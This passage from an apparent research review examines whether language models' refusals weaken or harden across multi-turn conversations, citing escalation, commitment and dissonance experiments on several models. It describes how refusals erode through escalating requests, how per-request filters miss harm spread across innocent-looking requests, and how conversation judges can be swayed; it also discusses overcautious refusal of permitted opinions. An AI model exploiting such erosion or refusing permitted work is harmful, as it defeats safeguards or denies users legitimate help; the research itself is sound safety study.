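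Jordan repeated the test on six of the models, using requests from public benchmarks that each model sometimes refused and sometimes granted. None became significantly more willing after a larger request. The share of requests Opus 5 granted fell by 13.3 points, but Jordan tried only 30 requests, once each per condition, so this is a net loss of four answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7. These results are good evidence that the large increase on the constructed questions doesn't apply to refusals in general, but they don't establish that a larger request makes Opus 5 stricter.

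### When consistency preserves a refusal

Jordan suggests that models stay consistent with their own previous turn, and that the outcome depends on what the earlier refusal covered. Most refusals of the constructed questions cited a lack of knowledge. A model that has declined to rank every organisation because it would be guessing can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself. Most of the benchmark requests asked for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send. A model that has refused to produce a whole text would contradict that refusal by producing part of it.

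Whether the models refused depended partly on what the request asked for. When Jordan had 265 refused requests for usable content rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same subject, the models answered 263 of them every time. Changing the earlier turn affected the results much less reliably.

The reading fits the results, but Jordan arrived at part of it after seeing them. Jordan had predicted that a larger request would help with refusals based on lack of knowledge but not with moral ones. The 60 questions could not test this because the coders did not agree on a moral ground for any of them. The benchmark requests mostly drew moral refusals, but they also differed from the constructed questions in many other ways.

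Consistency with the previous turn also can't explain all the results in the table. A refusal on a different subject gives a model no position on the small question to stay consistent with, yet it made five models significantly less likely to answer and made Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 more likely to. Jordan suggests that, for the Opus models, an extreme request may make a modest one seem reasonable by contrast. For the other models, one refusal may simply make another refusal a more likely continuation.

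People have also reacted in both ways. They were less willing in Snyder and Cunningham's telephone surveys and more willing in Cialdini's zoo experiment, probably because only Cialdini used the same requester both times. Jordan's user was the same throughout, so a change of requester can't explain why the models reacted differently.

An early refusal may therefore protect a model in the same way that early compliance weakens it. In safety tests that Jordan cites, attackers' success rate fell from 54.7 to 6.6 per cent when the model's first reply was a refusal. That comparison overstates the protection if models refuse at the start because a request is obviously harmful, and keep refusing for the same reason. Another experiment Jordan cites avoids this problem by inserting artificial examples of refusals into the text, and this also made attacks less successful.

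Unlike Milgram's experimenter, Jordan's user did not argue with the refusal. Arguing might wear the model down, or might lead it to refuse again, which would make further refusals even more likely.

### Changed opinions in GPT-4o

A model that justified itself would have to come to view its earlier acts more favourably because they were its own, which is more than being consistent with them. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, looked for something like this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin or, as a control, about a statistical topic. They then told it to ignore the essay and rate Putin on four questions using its general knowledge.

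The ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. That alone is weak evidence of dissonance, since a page of praise in a conversation could make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 900 conversations. In half of them, they told the model it could freely choose which essay to write, though one kind would be more useful to them. In the other half, they ordered it to write a particular essay. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift when the model appears to have a choice.

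| | Shift when ordered | Shift with apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.95 | 1.24 |
| After an essay against Putin | 0.81 | 1.09 |

The table gives the distance from the matching control group in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages. Both shifts were about a third larger when GPT-4o had an apparent choice than when Lehr and colleagues ordered it to write the essay. They had another model rate the essays, and differences in quality did not account for the increase. In people, an order usually removes most of the effect, but about three quarters of each shift remained in GPT-4o, so a simpler influence of the text seems to explain most of the shift.

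In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) repeated the first study with one change: in some conversations the user supplied the essay. The model's ratings again shifted in the direction of the essay, whether the model had written it or the user had supplied it. People may also change their minds after reading someone else's essay, but they have no act of their own to justify. The result shows that a model's ratings can shift without self-justification.

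The work by Cummins and colleagues doesn't explain the extra shift under apparent choice, because they did not vary choice. They argue that small changes in a prompt often have large, unintuitive effects on models, and that the phrase about choosing freely may be another example. In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the criticism and offer new data against it. They also say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient.

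A useful further test would be to tell the model that another assistant had freely chosen to write the essay. If the model's ratings shifted just as far, the wording about free choice would be enough to explain the shift. If the extra shift appeared only for the model's own essays, it would be harder to explain unless the model in some way represented the act as its own.

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) suggests that such shifts depend heavily on how researchers set up the model. It used simulated people built around three classic theories of attitude change to rerun older experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task. A "Minimal" version, apparently without any of the theories, showed no attitude change in any condition. If simulated people change their minds because a researcher has written a theory into them, they can help make that theory precise,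 but they are poor evidence that models have their own tendency to justify what they did.

Even the GPT-4o results concern opinions, not further acts. Like Festinger and Carlsmith, Lehr and colleagues did not then ask for anything more extreme.

### Responsibility for a losing investment

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated Staw's investment experiment in 2,000 trials with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In half of the trials, the model made the first choice of division itself. The table shows how much of the second sum, $20 million, went to the division chosen first.

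| | The division did badly | The division did well |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor chose it | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

Unlike Staw's students, the model gave less money to a failing division when it had chosen that division itself. The difference of about half a million dollars is small but statistically clear, and it is the opposite of what self-justification would predict. The model mostly based its funding on the financial results, regardless of who had made the first decision.

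The two halves differed in more than responsibility. When the model had made the first choice, Barkett and colleagues also told it that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement. Staw had only asked his students to write their names on the papers. A warning about sound judgement could make a model more cautious about a failing division, which would hide a weak tendency to defend its choice. Barkett and colleagues also kept the original dates of 1967 and 1972, so the model may have recognised Staw's case and given the answer a textbook on the subject would recommend.

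Barkett and colleagues got a very different result when they cast the model as a finance executive who had championed a failing division for more than twenty years. His reputation and stock options depended on the division, and he was getting divorced and paying for a child's college education. The model gave the division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget, and more than half in nearly every trial.

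This shows that a prompt can make o4-mini favour a failing division, but it doesn't show why. The experiment had no comparison group in which the executive had the same worries but somebody else had championed the division. His stock options alone gave him a financial reason to support it. The model was also playing a character, and a good portrayal of a man who can't give up on the division would include a bad investment.

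A third result, from pairs of models that discussed the decision, is best set aside because the reported averages are inconsistent. Barkett and colleagues report that equal partners escalated in 99.2 per cent of cases and pairs with one decision-maker in 46.2 per cent. But the average shares of money reported for the two groups imply an overall average of about 73 per cent, while the same table lists it as 49 per cent.

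The study is one of the few direct tests of whether responsibility for a past act makes a model more likely to continue on the same course, and its cleanest comparison found no sign of this. However, it tested only one model on one business case, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. A losing investment is also a mistake rather than a moral wrong, and a model trained to avoid harm might treat its own harmful replies differently from its own bad forecasts.

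### Other explanations for a lost refusal

At least four processes other than self-justification could lead a model to grant a request that follows milder ones. They can work together, but each depends on something different in the conversation, so researchers can look for each one separately. The table is a proposal based on how each process is supposed to work, and it includes self-justification for comparison.

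| Explanation | What weakens the refusal | Change that should restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of precedent | The model's earlier compliant replies | Remove those replies and keep the user's messages |
| A shifted reading of the conversation | The earlier subject and purpose, which make the last request look innocent | State plainly what the last request is for |
| Weakened instructions | The amount of text since the model's instructions | Repeat the instructions just before the last request |
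| Deference to the user | The user's evident wish for an answer | Have the user say that a refusal would be fine |
| Self-justification | Earlier replies that the model treats as its own | Attribute the same replies to another assistant |

An explanation based on precedent in context fits both the shock experiments with open-weight models and the commitment result. GPT-5 mini was tested in both of the 2026 experiments, and Jordan's comparison of its results gives this explanation slightly more support. In the commitment condition, an earlier answer raised the share of replies that were not outright refusals by 33 points, while an earlier large request raised compliance by only 5 points, which was not significant. The comparison is rough because the two experiments asked for different things.

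But answering one question does not by itself make a model more likely to answer the next. In Jordan's experiment, answering a factual question first made all nine models less willing to give the opinion requested next, by 17.8 points on average. If models simply copied their last response, they should have become more willing. They may copy something narrower, such as the kind of answer they gave. A model that had just stated a neutral fact would then give another neutral reply, and a polite refusal to name the worst organisation is fairly neutral. With the benchmark requests, answering a question first made little difference.

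A shifted reading explains that result more naturally. A factual question may lead the model to treat the conversation as a request for neutral information, in which a harsh opinion would be out of place. Similarly, the easier chemistry question may have made the next one look like part of a student's coursework. Jordan's rewritten requests show that models respond strongly to a request's apparent purpose. But the rewrites changed the request itself, whereas in a shifted reading the model would interpret an unchanged request differently.

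Weakened instructions can't explain either of the 2026 results, because the 36-point increase in the commitment condition and Jordan's reversals each came after a single short exchange. Length may matter in conversations with dozens of turns, where other research cited by Jordan finds that models perform worse in general. To measure the effect of length, researchers could fill a long conversation with harmless material and then make the objectionable request. If refusals weakened as much as in an escalating conversation of the same length, the escalation would be unnecessary.

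Models can defer strongly to users even without escalation. *When helpfulness backfires* gave five models medical requests that falsely treated equivalent drugs as different. Some models complied every time, although they had the knowledge to recognise that the request made no sense. Telling the models that they could refuse and reminding them to recall the facts improved the results. A general tendency to please users explains Jordan's experiment less convincingly. A user who asks again after a refusal clearly still wants an answer, yet several models became less willing to give one.

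The last row applies the change of name proposed for the shock experiment with buttons. A researcher could extend that test by letting the model correct the damage from an earlier act. The self-justification account predicts that the model would do so less often, and judge the act more leniently, when the record named the model as the one that had acted.

To learn whether small steps matter as well, the researcher would also have to vary their number and size before the same final request.

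### Testing and protecting refusals in conversation

Jordan recommends testing the same request both alone and after other exchanges. A single refusal rate can mislead in either direction. Haiku 4.5 granted 29.8 per cent of the constructed questions when they came first and almost none after a factual question, while Opus 5 more than doubled the share it granted after a larger request. A developer who used only the factual question as a baseline would have wrongly concluded that larger requests made Haiku 4.5 more compliant.

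Jordan also counts blocks by a provider's filter separately from refusals by the model. If a filter examines each request alone and stops it before the model answers, the model's earlier compliance doesn't affect the filter's decision. But such a filter can miss harm spread across several requests that each look innocent, which is a good reason to have a second system judge the entire conversation.

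A judge that reads the entire conversation has the disadvantage of also reading everything that influenced the first model. Cummins and colleagues found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings even when GPT-4o had not written it, so a language model judge may be influenced by the earlier replies even though it did not write them. Asking the judge to list what the user would have obtained by the end, before it reads the model's reasons for helping, might reduce this influence.

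Judging the whole conversation could also make a system too strict. In Jordan's experiment, the final request was for the same hedged opinion whatever came before it, and Jordan notes that under OpenAI's published specification, models should not refuse such requests because of their topic. Refusing it because the user had earlier asked for an insulting ranking would protect nobody. The history matters much more when the user is combining several answers into something usable, because the last answer may complete something the model would have refused to provide in one piece.
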